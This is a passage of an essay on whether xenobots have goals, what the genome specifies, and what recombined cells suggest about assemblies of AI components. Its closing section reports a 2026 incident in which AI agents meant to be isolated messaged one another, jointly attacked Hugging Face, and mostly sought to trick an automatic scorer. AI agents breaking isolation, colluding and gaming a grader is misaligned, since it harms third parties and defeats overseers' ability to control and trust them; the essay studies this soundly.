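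Bongard thinks that the usual distinctions between body and brain, or machine and program, do not apply here. He describes development as a path through a space of attractors, in which the frog is one stable form and changes in the surroundings can push the same cells into others. He may well be right, but an attractor doesn't have to be a goal, as the ball in the bowl shows. Bongard also says of self-replicating xenobots that "the shape is the tape", meaning that their geometry serves as the stored program. The C-shaped parents are evidence for this, since their shape alone made them better at gathering cells. But a stored target has to be separate from the present anatomy. If the shape is the program, no record remains of what the shape should have been once it is damaged. Bongard's view therefore counts against a represented goal, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

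Levin makes the boldest claim, that without the embryo's signals the skin cells form a moving "proto-organism" by default, when they could have died, spread into a flat layer or wandered off. Natural selection has never favoured a good xenobot, so something else must explain the form.

It is hard to say, however, which behaviour is the default. A xenobot's cells no longer receive signals from the rest of the embryo, but they still receive them from one another. The making of neurobots showed that cap cells become nerve instead of skin if experimenters keep them apart for a while. Embryologists explain this by the loss of BMP, a signal that cap cells exchange and that keeps them on course to become skin. Cells that receive even fewer signals than a xenobot's therefore do something different, so there is no obvious reason to regard forming a ball as the default.

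Selection never acted on xenobots themselves, but that doesn't show that they have goals either. It shaped the cilia and the adhesion proteins for their work in the tadpole, and they keep working in the dish. A drop of blood on a glass slide is round because of surface tension, though selection never favoured that shape. Levin concedes that once someone has discovered a xenobot's abilities, they can be explained by known features of cells working in new ways through the laws of physics, but he complains that nobody predicts them beforehand. That is fair in general, but less so for the swimming ball, because anyone who had seen an animal cap in culture and a tadpole gliding over gel had good reason to expect one.

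Levin also says in the essay that nobody has yet made claims about how much agency xenobots have. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Popular Science that xenobots had learned to replicate.

### Does the response to sound make a difference?

Kriegman wrote that xenobots lack a known link between sensing and movement. Two years later, Levin's laboratory reported that they swim faster and straighter during a 300 Hz tone, which does look like some kind of link. A preliminary survey in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* had found responses from 50 to 300 Hz, with the strongest at 300 Hz.

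The straighter path is more informative than the speed. A ball that moves at speed v and turns at a rate of ω radians per second swims in a circle of radius

R = v/ω

Suppose the ball moves at 0.1 mm per second and turns at 0.1 radians per second, so that its circle has a radius of 1 mm. For something this small and slow, both speed and turning rate are roughly proportional to how hard the cilia push. If the tone made every bundle push 50% harder, the ball would move at 0.15 mm per second and turn at 0.15 radians per second, so it would complete the same circle sooner. Since the real paths became straighter, the tone must have affected some cilia more than others, or changed how the ball lay in the dish.

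Either effect could occur without any coordination. Each ciliated cell might respond to the vibration on its own, and the path would change because some cells are more sensitive than others. Or the vibration might tip a swimming xenobot slightly, which is Kriegman's explanation for apparent decisions. The xenobots without cilia stayed in place during the tone, but a slight tilt would be easy to miss in a xenobot that isn't swimming. Filming marked xenobots from the side would show whether they tip, and measuring how fast the cilia beat on different parts of the surface would show whether some respond more than others.

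The result therefore weakens Kriegman's statement but doesn't overturn it. Something in the xenobot responds to vibration, and the xenobot's movement changes. For the movement to be guided by sensing, as he uses the term, the xenobot would have to direct its movement according to the sound, for example by approaching or avoiding the source. An experimenter could test this by vibrating one end of a long dish and checking whether xenobots collect at either end.

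Neurobots might be more likely to pass such a test. Boettner reports in *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system* that many genes involved in frog vision are more active in neurobots than in xenobots without nerves. Levin suggests that neurobots may be developing some kind of visual system. The gene activity is a reason to test this, but Levin's team had not yet checked for the proteins or tested whether light affects how neurobots move.

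### Do carved xenobots escape the objection?

The most common complaint about the project on social media, according to Pioneer Works, was that xenobots are animal caps under a new name. Blackiston replies that animal caps are only the simplest of his designs. The team has also made pyramids, rings, and bodies with two or four legs, some driven by heart muscle.

This succeeds as a defence of the engineering, since no animal cap walks on heart muscle in a direction that a computer has predicted. But it doesn't support the claim that the cells have goals. The carved xenobots differ from animal caps because people chose their shape and placed their muscle. When the cells were left to form a body unaided, the balls they formed were animal caps.

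To escape this dilemma, someone would have to find a body that cells form unaided and that embryologists would not have expected. Neurobots are perhaps the nearest candidate, since nerve growth seems to lengthen them in a way nobody designed. But people added the nerve cells, and the longer shape varies between neurobots.

### Robot, organoid or organism?

Much of the public argument has been about names. Davies cannot see why clumps of cells with flailing cilia deserve to be called "bots". Blackiston answers that something is a robot if it is rationally designed, autonomous and able to do work that people specify, whatever its material. He points out that engineers have built robots from pine cones and oat seeds, which move as they take up moisture. By the same standard, he thinks an unmodified animal cap should keep its old name. He prefers "biomachine" for constructs whose movement someone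 has designed or put to use.

Knoepfler concludes in *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids* (2024) that anthrobots may differ from organoids, some of which also move, mostly in what their makers intend, since organoids are meant to imitate an organ while biobots are meant to do a job. That seems right for anthrobots. Earlier researchers had grown similar balls of airway cells with cilia on the outside, but usually kept them fixed in gel to study lung disease and did not examine how they would move if released.

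Researchers disagree about whether xenobots are organisms. Blackiston told Pioneer Works that biologists disagree sharply about how to define the word. He does not consider his constructs organisms by any definition, whereas Levin calls them proto-organisms. In *Living robots*, Coghlan and Leins argue that xenobots may be life-forms but are not organisms, because they lack the integrated processes by which an organism maintains itself. A xenobot does close its wounds, but it soon dies unless someone supplies it with nutrients.

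Whether a xenobot has goals doesn't depend on which of these names we use. A thermostat has a set point but is not an organism, and an organism could maintain itself without storing a description of its anatomy. Still, calling a xenobot a "proto-organism" encourages people to expect goals. Blackiston evidently saw this risk, since he asked Pioneer Works to avoid words such as "goal" and "intelligence".

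### The five questions applied to xenobots

The questions from the debate about purpose are a better guide than the names.

| Question | Evidence from xenobots | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Do they return after a disturbance? | They close cuts and become round again | Cells that stick together round up, and surface cells form skin |
| Do they reach the same end from many starts? | Whole caps and piles of loose cells both become ciliated balls | Both consist of the same tissue |
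| Does the response depend on distance from the end? | Not tested | – |
| Can the end state change while the machinery stays the same? | Carved bodies keep their shape for a time | Carving changes the machinery itself |
| Is the end state defined only for the group? | Roundness and circling belong to the whole ball | The same is true of a drop of oil or a toy boat |

Xenobots do best on the first two questions, which a ball in a bowl also passes. Carving them resembles reshaping the bowl more than turning a dial to give the cells a new end state. The offspring of C-shaped parents were round, so the carved shape did not become a target for them either.

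There is currently no good evidence that a xenobot has a represented goal. It corrects errors in the modest sense that it repairs its surface, much as the embryo's own skin would. Based on the measurements so far, Davies and Blackiston are right that ciliated tissue is a sufficient description of the simplest xenobots. However, xenobots haven't failed the more demanding tests in the third row, which is empty because nobody has run them.

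### Experiments that could reveal a goal

Levin invites readers to register predictions about what such cells will do before anyone finds out. This is the best proposal in the joint essay, and sceptics should welcome it as much as he does, because each side can easily explain a result it already knows. Anyone registering a prediction would have to specify which form or behaviour the xenobot will restore, how closely and by when, and so finally define what would count as a mistake.

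Size is the simplest thing to change. If two balls 0.5 mm across fuse, the new ball will be about 0.63 mm across, with only 1.59 times the surface area of one original. If every ciliated cell stays on the outside, those cells will be 26% more crowded. The crowding might later return to normal, but ciliated cells could achieve that by keeping a certain distance from their neighbours, with no information about the whole ball. It would be more surprising if the fused ball shrank to 0.5 mm while unfused siblings of the same age kept their size. That would suggest that the group restores a particular size, and the experimenter could then look for the mechanism that detects it.

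Removing a xenobot's cilia is of limited use as a test. The xenobot might regrow them all and return to its old circular path. Rao, Subramanianbalachandar and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of cilia regeneration in Xenopus multiciliated epithelium in vivo*, studied frog skin cells that regrow their cilia in the living embryo. If each cell on a xenobot can do the same, the xenobot will return to its old path without any cell registering that path.

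A better test would disturb the xenobot's path without injuring any cells. Suppose an experimenter sticks a tiny bead to one side of a xenobot, and the extra drag reduces the radius of its circle from 1 mm to 0.5 mm. A windup toy would keep to the smaller circle while the bead stayed on. If the xenobot had the goal of swimming in its usual circle, and could adjust its cilia to do so, the radius should drift back towards 1 mm with the bead still attached. As a second check, the experimenter could then remove the bead. A xenobot that had adjusted to it should at first swim in a wider circle than usual, because the adjustment would briefly outlast the drag.

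Cilia may beat harder when the water resists them, so a partial recovery could still come from each cell reacting to its own load. A full return to the old radius, with beads of several sizes and on either side of the body, would be much harder to explain that way. Knoepfler also asks whether laboratories outside the original team have reproduced xenobot behaviour. Many outside laboratories already know how to grow an animal cap, so they could run this test too.

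## What the genome specifies

A xenobot and a tadpole can have the same genome, and so can a one-headed and a two-headed flatworm. Levin concludes from such cases that DNA does not directly specify anatomy. But an account of what the genome specifies also has to explain why frog eggs never grow into newts and why a change in a fly's DNA can give it legs where its antennae should be.

### Four accounts of the genome

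The comparison of the genome to a computer program dates from 1961. Unlike a blueprint, a program contains steps and no picture of the result. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, trace the comparison to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, to François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who studied how bacteria switch genes on and off. The bacterium *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Jacob and Monod suggested that similar switches could make an animal's cells differ from one another. Mayr thought the comparison gave biologists a respectable way to describe development as directed towards an end.

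In *biological and technological information processing*, Levin denies that DNA is a program for what to make. In a 2020 interview with Grow by Ginkgo, he compared the proteins that DNA encodes to hardware and the organism's moment-to-moment physiology to software. People can switch from Photoshop to Microsoft Word without rewiring the computer, and Levin thinks experimenters can likewise change what cells build without changing their genes. His laboratory's page at Tufts University describes the contents of DNA as protein sequences and compares tissues' voltage patterns to the contents of a computer's working memory.

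Mitchell, a geneticist, and Cheney, a computer scientist, think the genome encodes a generative model of the organism. They compare it to part of a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network. One half of such a network might compress pictures of horses into a few numbers, and the other half expands those numbers into a picture of a new horse. No single number stands for a leg or a tail. In the comparison, evolution does the compressing over many generations, DNA corresponds to the few numbers, and the embryo does the expanding. Unlike the network, the embryo has to build the machinery for this as it develops.

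The human genome is too small to list the position and type of every cell in the body. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and recording which of four kinds each one is takes two bits. That makes about 6 billion bits for roughly 30 trillion cells, or about one bit for every 5,000 cells. Mitchell and Cheney think the genome instead sets conditions under which cells, following ordinary chemistry and physics, tend to produce a body of the right kind.

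Developmental systems theory, which Mitchell and Cheney associate with Susan Oyama, treats the genome as one resource among several. An animal also inherits an egg cell, an environment and, in some species, a culture, and no single resource contains the plan. Noble and Bourret (2026) take a similar view in *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse*. They call DNA a passive template and point out that offspring also inherit the structures of the egg, which they estimate would take at least as much information to describe as the genome. But the amount of information needed to describe something is a poor guide to its importance. Recording the position of every molecule in a glass of water would also take an enormous amount of information, yet stirring the water changes those positions without changing anything that matters. We need to know which differences in the egg lead to differences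 in the animal.

The four accounts lead to somewhat different expectations.

| Account | Same genome, new surroundings | Same surroundings, altered genome |
|---|---|---|
| Program | the usual body, a variant that the program allows for, or a failure | an altered step and a matching change in the body |
| Hardware and software | new but orderly bodies, some of which persist when the surroundings return to normal | little change where cells can compensate |
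| Generative model | one of several stable forms, perhaps including some that selection never favoured | mostly small effects on many traits, occasionally a large one |
| Developmental systems | changes that can be as far-reaching as those from DNA | changes that depend on the egg and the environment too |

These expectations overlap, and the first account is especially hard to refute because its defenders can always say after an experiment that the program had a branch for that case. They hardly need to propose a special branch for xenobots, whose cells do roughly what frog skin cells do anyway.

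### Frog mouthparts on a newt

In *The Organizer-Effect in Embryonic Development*, Spemann (1935) describes exchanging pieces between embryos of two newt species, one dark and one pale, at the start of gastrulation. The transplanted tissue developed according to its new location. Pale tissue that would have become skin formed part of the dark newt's brain and eye, and dark tissue that would have become brain formed skin over the pale newt's gills.

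The two newts have much the same organs, so these grafts could not show what determines the kind of organ. In 1932 Spemann and Oscar Schotté used a newt and a frog, whose larvae have different mouthparts. A newt larva has true teeth and a pair of rod-like balancers near its mouth, while a tadpole has horny jaws and suckers. They took tissue from a frog embryo that would normally have become trunk skin and placed it where a newt embryo would form its mouth. The newt larva grew a tadpole's horny jaws and suckers. Signals from the newt had determined where the frog tissue formed mouthparts, but the tissue itself had determined their kind.

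A physiological memory of a frog's mouth is an unlikely explanation. The graft came from a part of the body that never forms a mouth, at a stage when no frog mouth yet existed, so it can't have brought a frog mouth's voltage pattern with it. The difference between the two kinds of mouth must depend on something that frog cells carry even in that part of the body.

The signals from the host may not contain much detail either. Spemann reports that tissue from animals as different as tapeworms and humans could make a newt embryo's outer layer form the beginnings of a nervous system. Even oleic acid, a simple fatty acid, could do it. He inferred that most of the complexity lies in the responding tissue.

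However, the graft consisted of whole cells, so it contained frog cytoplasm as well as frog DNA. Separating their effects requires putting the nucleus of one species into the egg of another. According to *Development and Heredity in the Interwar Period* (Brandt, 2022), Spemann's colleague Fritz Baltzer fertilised newt eggs that had no nucleus, so the sperm supplied the only chromosomes. Spemann imagined moving the nucleus of a specialised cell into an egg without one, which he called a "fantastical" experiment because nobody could yet do it.

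Researchers later did something very similar with fish, putting carp nuclei into goldfish eggs. The clones had carp chromosomes but fewer vertebrae than carp normally have. Noble and Bourret describe the number as intermediate between the two species and use the clones to argue that the egg also shapes the body. That seems right for the clones. But as Mitchell and Cheney point out, the previous generation's DNA directs what goes into an egg, so the goldfish genome may have acted through the egg it helped make. Breeding from the clones would help test this, because their own eggs would form under the direction of carp DNA. If their offspring had as many vertebrae as ordinary carp, the egg's influence would have lasted only one generation.

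### Legs in place of antennae

Mutations allow the reverse test, in which the surroundings stay the same and the genome changes. Homeotic mutations turn one body part into another. Flies with certain mutations of the gene *Antennapedia* have legs on their heads in place of antennae. In the 1970s the geneticist Edward Lewis combined mutations affecting another gene, *Ultrabithorax*, and bred flies with four wings. The second pair grew in place of the small balancing organs that flies normally have behind their wings.

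In these flies the protein itself can be normal. The mutations alter the DNA that controls the gene, which changes where in the body cells make the protein. Describing the contents of DNA as protein sequences therefore leaves out much of what matters most for anatomy. Mitchell and Cheney consider the controlling sequences at least as important as those that encode proteins, and Noble and Bourret note that only about 5% of the genome is a template for protein. Levin could count the controlling sequences as hardware, but then the hardware would already contain much of what determines where a leg goes.

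A homeotic mutation, though, selects a body part that the animal can already make, as the voltage at the end of a flatworm fragment does, so it doesn't show that a gene contains a plan of a leg. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory switched on the gene *eyeless* in the wrong parts of developing flies, which then grew eyes on their legs and wings. The equivalent mouse gene also produced fly eyes, so once again the signal determined where the organ formed and the responding tissue determined what kind it was.

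An experimenter can produce something like a four-winged fly without altering its DNA. Conrad Waddington exposed young fly embryos to ether vapour, and in some of them the balancing organs became wing-like. He kept breeding from the strains that responded, and eventually some flies developed this way without any ether because of the combination of genes he had selected.

Genes and surroundings can act on the same developmental switch. Ether changed the number of wings in Waddington's flies, and mutations reliably change it too, so the ether result doesn't show that wing number is not in the fly's genome. For the same reason, the two-headed worms produced with octanol don't show that head number is not in the worm's genome.

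### What counts as software?

People who compare organisms to computers disagree about what the software is. Many synthetic biologists apply the term to the DNA code. *From Genetic Determinism to Epigenetic Regulation*, a 2026 review, reports that some molecular biologists apply it to the epigenome, which includes chemical marks that affect which genes a cell reads. Levin applies it to the physiology of the whole tissue. Each use is reasonable because each refers to something that can change while other parts stay the same. For example, an engineer can insert a new gene into a bacterium and the existing machinery will read it, so DNA is software relative to that machinery.

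Genes encode the channels that carry a tissue's voltage, but this is not a good objection to Levin. A computer's memory also consists of manufactured parts, yet the factory's drawings do not show what a user will store in it. What matters is whether the voltage pattern can change while the parts stay the same. Nobody edited the DNA of the octanol-treated worms, but their cells may have gone on making different amounts of channel protein. Levin counts proteins as hardware, so in that case the hardware would have changed too. Measuring these proteins in the normal-looking worms that later grow two heads would help settle this.

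The comparison works much better in a neural cellular automaton, a simulated tissue in which every cell follows the same trainable rule. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, used such tissues, which grow from a single cell into the picture of an emoji. Each cell updates its state like this:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + f(Xₜ, θ)

Here x is the state of one cell, X contains the states of that cell and its eight neighbours, and θ stands for the weights of a small neural network that all the cells share. The weights correspond to gene regulation and the states to physiology. Earlier researchers had produced different pictures from the same weights by giving the cells different information, as one would expect from Levin's comparison. Hartl, Levin and colleagues changed the weights instead.

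They found that quite simple changes were enough. If W is a table of weights, a rank-one change has the form

W′ = W + αuvᵀ

where u and v are lists of numbers and α sets the strength of the change. A table with 100 rows and 50 columns has 5,000 weights, but u and v together have only 150 numbers. One such change made the finished emoji wider or narrower, and another made it taller or shorter. The changes also worked on other emojis that shared the same basic network, without further training, and mostly preserved their internal features. After training about 25,000 versions of the network, the team found further directions of change that affected visual style or split the picture symmetrically.

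This result somewhat weakens one of Levin's own arguments. In 2023 Levin wrote that nobody can in general work out which protein sequences would produce a desired anatomy, and that this limits what gene editing can do. If real gene regulation has a few controls like those in the simulation, the problem could be much easier for some changes, such as size. But the simulation produced emojis, not animals, and the team could train the weights directly against the target picture, which nobody can do with an embryo.

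Embryos also lack the simulation's clean division between weights and states. In the simulation, growth never alters the weights, just as running a program doesn't alter a computer's processor. But in an embryo, a cell's state determines which genes it expresses, and the resulting proteins change how it expresses other genes later.

The hardware comparison also appears in arguments about evolution. Shreesha (2023), in *Role of Morphogenetic Competency on Evolution*, a thesis that Levin supervised, simulated embryos as rows of numbered cells that scored best in ascending order. Some embryos kept the order that their genes gave them, while in others the cells could swap places with neighbours before selection. When the cells could sort themselves, selection tended to improve the sorting and leave the genes for the starting order imperfect, because embryos that sorted well could score well even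 from a bad starting order. Shreesha thinks this may explain how planarians regenerate so accurately with irregular chromosomes. But the programmers had decided which order was correct, and where the ability to sort could evolve, a gene encoded it. Selection had shifted from genes for laying out the anatomy to genes for correcting it, so the outcome still depended on the genome.

### Can anyone predict a mixed animal?

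Levin's other argument starts from the limits on predicting anatomy from genomes. Axolotl embryos form legs, but frog embryos do not. Biologists know both genomes, but Levin says they cannot tell whether an embryo with half frog cells and half axolotl cells would have legs, or whether any legs it formed would contain frog cells. He adds that nobody can predict even a single species' anatomy from its genome without comparing that genome to one from a species whose anatomy is already known.

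This shows how little we know about groups of cells, but not that the missing information is outside the genome. A few simple rules fully determine what happens in the Game of Life, but people usually have to run it to find out. Spemann and Schotté's newt was also a mixed animal, and it followed a rule that people could apply to later grafts. The rule predicts that newt tissue in the mouth region of a frog embryo will form newt mouthparts, and later experiments found that it does. A mixture of loose frog and axolotl cells is harder to predict, because neither species would clearly be the host.

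### Does ordinary plasticity cover these cases?

Biologists have long accepted that one genotype can give rise to different forms. The temperature of the nest determines the sex of many reptiles, and ants with similar genomes can become workers, soldiers or queens. In its simplest form, the idea is that

P = f(G, E)

where P is the anatomy, G the genome and E the environment. Levin thinks this picture is incomplete, because it treats the outcome as an input working its way through a mechanical process and leaves out the cells' ability to solve problems.

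The formula does leave something out, though not necessarily problem-solving. A one-headed worm and a two-headed worm can have the same genome and live in the same water, so G and E are equal and P is not. We have to add the present state of the body, S:

P = f(G, E, S)

But we need S for reptiles too. A male and a female turtle can live at the same temperature years after different nest temperatures determined their sexes, so lasting effects of a brief cue are part of ordinary plasticity. The worms are more unusual because the difference persists when each piece of a cut-up worm rebuilds a body.

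Levin told Grow by Ginkgo about a single-celled animal whose descendants had reversed cilia after an experimenter turned its cilia the wrong way. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported a similar result in *Paramecium*, where reversed rows of cilia persisted over hundreds of generations. New cilia take their direction from the old ones, so the cell copies the arrangement without any change in its DNA. This is good evidence for developmental systems theory, since offspring inherit a structural difference through something other than the genome. But it isn't evidence that the cell is pursuing a goal, because the cell copies the reversed arrangement as faithfully as it would copy the normal one.

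Xenobots also differ from worker ants in that natural selection has never favoured them. Mitchell and Cheney's account allows for this, because a network of genes can have stable states that selection never acted on, and unusual conditions can push cells into them. They give cancer as an example and suggest that whole bodies could have such states too. If so, a body can be new and orderly without its cells having solved a problem.

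### Facts and choices of description

Much of this dispute is about what "specify" means. All four accounts agree that the genome does not contain a readable description of the body. But differences in DNA largely determine which species' anatomy develops from a normal egg in normal surroundings, and in that sense the genome does specify anatomy. Levin came close to saying this when he told Grow by Ginkgo that a planarian's genes provide hardware that produces the electrical pattern for one head and one tail by default, and that a frog's genes give it a system that "encodes the rough outline of a correct frog face".

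The positions are also converging. Hartl and colleagues now write that the genome instantiates a generative model, in almost the same words as Mitchell and Cheney. Mitchell and Cheney accept that the genome and the egg together could be called the generative model, which is close to developmental systems theory, but they still think the genome has a distinctive role as a store of information. Whether to call the genome a program, a model or a resource is mostly a choice of description, to be judged by whether it suggests useful experiments.

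In the octanol experiments, changing only the state of the cells produced just a few different bodies, and at least some of the unusual head shapes did not last, whereas the differences between species persist as long as their DNA does. On present evidence, the genome determines most of the range of possible bodies, and the state of the cells determines which of a few of them develops.

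## What recombined cells suggest about recombined AI components

The same frog cells can become part of a tadpole or form a swimming ball, so knowing what a cell contains and can do isn't enough to predict the body it will help to build. Levin thinks this matters well beyond biology. In his part of the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, he writes that research on biobots could help people to predict "systems composed of competent components", and he considers this important for avoiding threats to humanity's survival. He doesn't set out a formal argument about AI, but one could put it like this:

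1. Unmodified cells can form wholes that natural selection never shaped.
2. Those wholes have goals that none of their cells has.
3. AI components resemble cells in the relevant ways.
4. Testing AI components separately therefore does not settle what an assembly of them will pursue.

### Do the premises hold?

Xenobots are enough to establish the first premise. Developers do something similar when they connect AI models that nobody trained to work together.

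The second premise is much weaker, because there is no good evidence yet that xenobots have goals. Without that premise, the argument still supports the more modest conclusion that an assembly may behave in ways that tests of its parts did not reveal. Studying a single skin cell would not have revealed that a ball of them pushes loose cells into piles. Such behaviour can do harm without being anyone's goal, just as a traffic jam creeps backwards along a motorway although every driver in it wants to go forwards.

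The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop the behaviour. A group with a goal might find another way to reach it if the first way is blocked, which a traffic jam does not do when the police close the motorway.

The second premise could be true of AI even if it is false of xenobots. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyses a standard kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to make those predictions accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part has the goal of maximising the actual reward, but the pair behaves as if it had that goal.

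Suppose the left button gives a reward of 3 and the right button gives 5, but the critic predicts 6 for the left and 4 for the right. The actor presses left and gets 3, so the critic lowers that prediction to 3. The actor then presses right and gets 5, so the critic raises that prediction to 5 and the actor keeps pressing right. If an experimenter then cuts the right button's reward to 1, the critic's prediction for it falls and the actor goes back to the left button. Together, the actor and critic return to the highest available reward after a disturbance, which neither could do alone.

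Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as a single agent if doing so predicts what it does. Any behaviour would maximise a goal that values every outcome equally, so they count a group as a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes when circumstances change. The actor-critic example shows that a whole can have a goal its parts lack, but because people designed the actor and the critic to work together, it doesn't show that such goals appear unplanned.

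Whether the third premise holds depends on the components. The cells of one body have almost the same genome, and evolution has favoured their cooperation for hundreds of millions of years. A skin cell leaves no offspring, but the body's eggs or sperm pass on its genes. Levin describes cancer as parts defecting from the goals of the whole, and says that today's robots are safe from such defection. An assembly of AI agents may be vulnerable to it. Copies of one model share their training, models from different companies may share only an instruction, and the agents of two rival traders may share neither.

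If a thousand copies of a model receive the same instruction and all pursue it, we could have predicted that by observing one copy. A goal of the group's own would be more surprising, and better evidence for the argument, if the members had little in common.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied an assembly so simple that it leaves no room for undiscovered mechanisms. Programs usually sort a list by moving its numbers around from outside. Here each of 100 numbers moved itself, like an organ finding its place between head and tail, according to one of three rules:

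- **Bubble:** the number compares itself with its neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order.
- **Insertion:** the number swaps only with its left neighbour, and only when everything to its left is already in order.
- **Selection:** the number tries to take the leftmost place. If a smaller number is there, it tries the next place to the right.

The lists sorted themselves under all three rules. Zhang and colleagues then made some numbers faulty. When three numbers could not start a swap but could still be moved by others, Bubble lists ended with an average of 2.6 numbers out of order and Selection lists with 13.2. When three numbers could not be moved at all, Selection lists did better, with an average of 2.9 out of order against 5.4 for Bubble lists. Testing only one kind of fault would therefore have been misleading about which rule works better with the other.

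The lists also sometimes became less sorted before becoming more sorted, and under Bubble and Insertion this effect grew with the number of faults. Zhang and colleagues call it delayed gratification and see it as a simple form of problem-solving. But the effect depends on how one measures progress. They count the numbers that are larger than their left neighbour. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3 there are two (4 and 3). If 4 and 1 swap places, as the Bubble rule requires, the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3 and only one is left (4), so the list seems less sorted. If we instead count the pairs in the wrong order, the swap reduces them from three to two. Every Bubble or Insertion swap corrects exactly one pair and leaves the others as they were, so by this measure the list never becomes less sorted.

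The most striking result came from lists in which half the numbers followed one rule and half another. Numbers with the same rule tended to gather during sorting, although no rule depends on which rule a neighbour follows. About half of all neighbours should match by chance. Zhang and colleagues compared the highest share of matching neighbours with the highest share in control lists, where the two groups had different labels but followed the same rule.

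| Mixture | Same rule, different labels | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and Selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bubble and Insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Selection and Insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The clusters were therefore real but modest, and they broke up as the lists became fully sorted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such behaviour may aim at a particular level of clustering, but they also offer a simpler explanation, which their follow-up supports. Selection lists need about 1,100 swaps, while Bubble and Insertion lists need about 2,450 to 2,480, so Selection numbers may reach their region of the list first and end up next to one another. When the lists contained repeated values, clusters lasted to the end of the sorting in the two mixtures with Selection, but not in the mixture of Bubble and Insertion, which work at similar speeds.

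The clustering looks like a by-product of the two types progressing at different speeds. One could test this by slowing the Selection numbers until both types progressed at the same rate. The clustering should then disappear if speed caused it, but if clustering is a goal, the numbers might still come together in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed numbers that sorted upwards with numbers that sorted downwards. Each list began with about half its numbers in increasing order. That share rose to 74% when Bubble sorted upwards and Insertion downwards, and fell to 38% when Insertion sorted upwards and Selection downwards. None of the rules was designed to produce either figure. This supports the modest conclusion, since someone who knew only the direction in which each number sorted would not have known where the list would settle.

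### Groups of language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it becomes an agent when it can take actions as well as write. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned that developers were testing such agents in isolation although the agents would soon interact. They called group goals speculative and said they knew of no example among advanced agents. They imagined moderation programs on a social network that each filter posts or increase engagement but together shift users' political views. The shift would look like a goal if the programs restored it after something else reversed it.

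In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured coordination in a guessing game. Ten agents, all running the model GPT-4.1, each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly at this. For example, if the total is 20 too high and all ten lower their guesses by 5, it becomes 30 too low. The group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

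Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with an occupation and a personality. In the third, they received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To tell a coordinated group from a collection of individuals, Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a simple example. Knowing the position of one switch tells you nothing about whether the light is on, but knowing both tells you everything. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, split the information that two parts X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y as follows:

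I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

One proposal is that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task, meaning information available only from the members taken together. Exact clones that always act alike can provide only redundant information, because each one tells you the same thing. This is a useful test of whether a group is more than its members, but it doesn't test for goals. A staircase light controlled by two switches has no goals, yet it has as much synergy as two switches can have, because you need to know the positions of both to tell whether the light is on.

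Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions. Only about 3.5% of single groups passed the usual threshold for significance, less than the 5% or so expected by chance, but the combined evidence was very strong, and a second test that corrected for bias gave the same result. Stable coordination appeared only in the third condition, where the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error. Yet the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Synergy predicted success only when combined with agreement among the agents.

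Riedl describes the third condition as a deep basin of attraction, but inferred this from statistics rather than by disturbing the groups and seeing whether they recovered. Every agent was also instructed to match the target, so the groups developed only the division of roles that served this aim, not the aim itself.

Order can arise with even less contact between the parts. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) treated each query to a model as a particle that has no memory and receives information only about its neighbours. Such particles can arrange themselves into an ordered pattern, though without some randomness they can get stuck in a poor one. Here too, Wang gave every particle the same goal.

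Wang's method suggests that testing components separately may still reveal a good deal if the tests include how they respond to one another. A researcher can measure a particle's responses to various neighbours before any group exists, then compare the real group with what those responses predict. Similarly, embryologists learned more about an animal cap by adding signals to it than by watching it in isolation.

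### Merged models

Developers can also combine two models by averaging their weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds. The result is more like a hybrid animal than a group of cells, because it has no separate members that could work together or conflict. The second premise therefore doesn't apply in its usual form.

Testing components separately can still mislead us about how they will behave when combined. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights. One version has weights 1 and 4 and another has 4 and 1, so both multiply the input by 4. Averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply it by 6.25. Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported in 2024 that popular methods for merging models transferred one model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. The unsafe behaviour is a reason to test the merged model, but it is not a new goal, since one of the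 original models already behaved that way.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, while the AI company OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

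Nobody had assigned the attack, and the agents together reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. This looks more like a group goal than anything in Riedl's game. But about 95% of the agents were instances of one model, and all or nearly all had the same kind of task. Many of those tasks were impossible by mistake, so the agents shared the objective of making the automatic scorer pass them anyway. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

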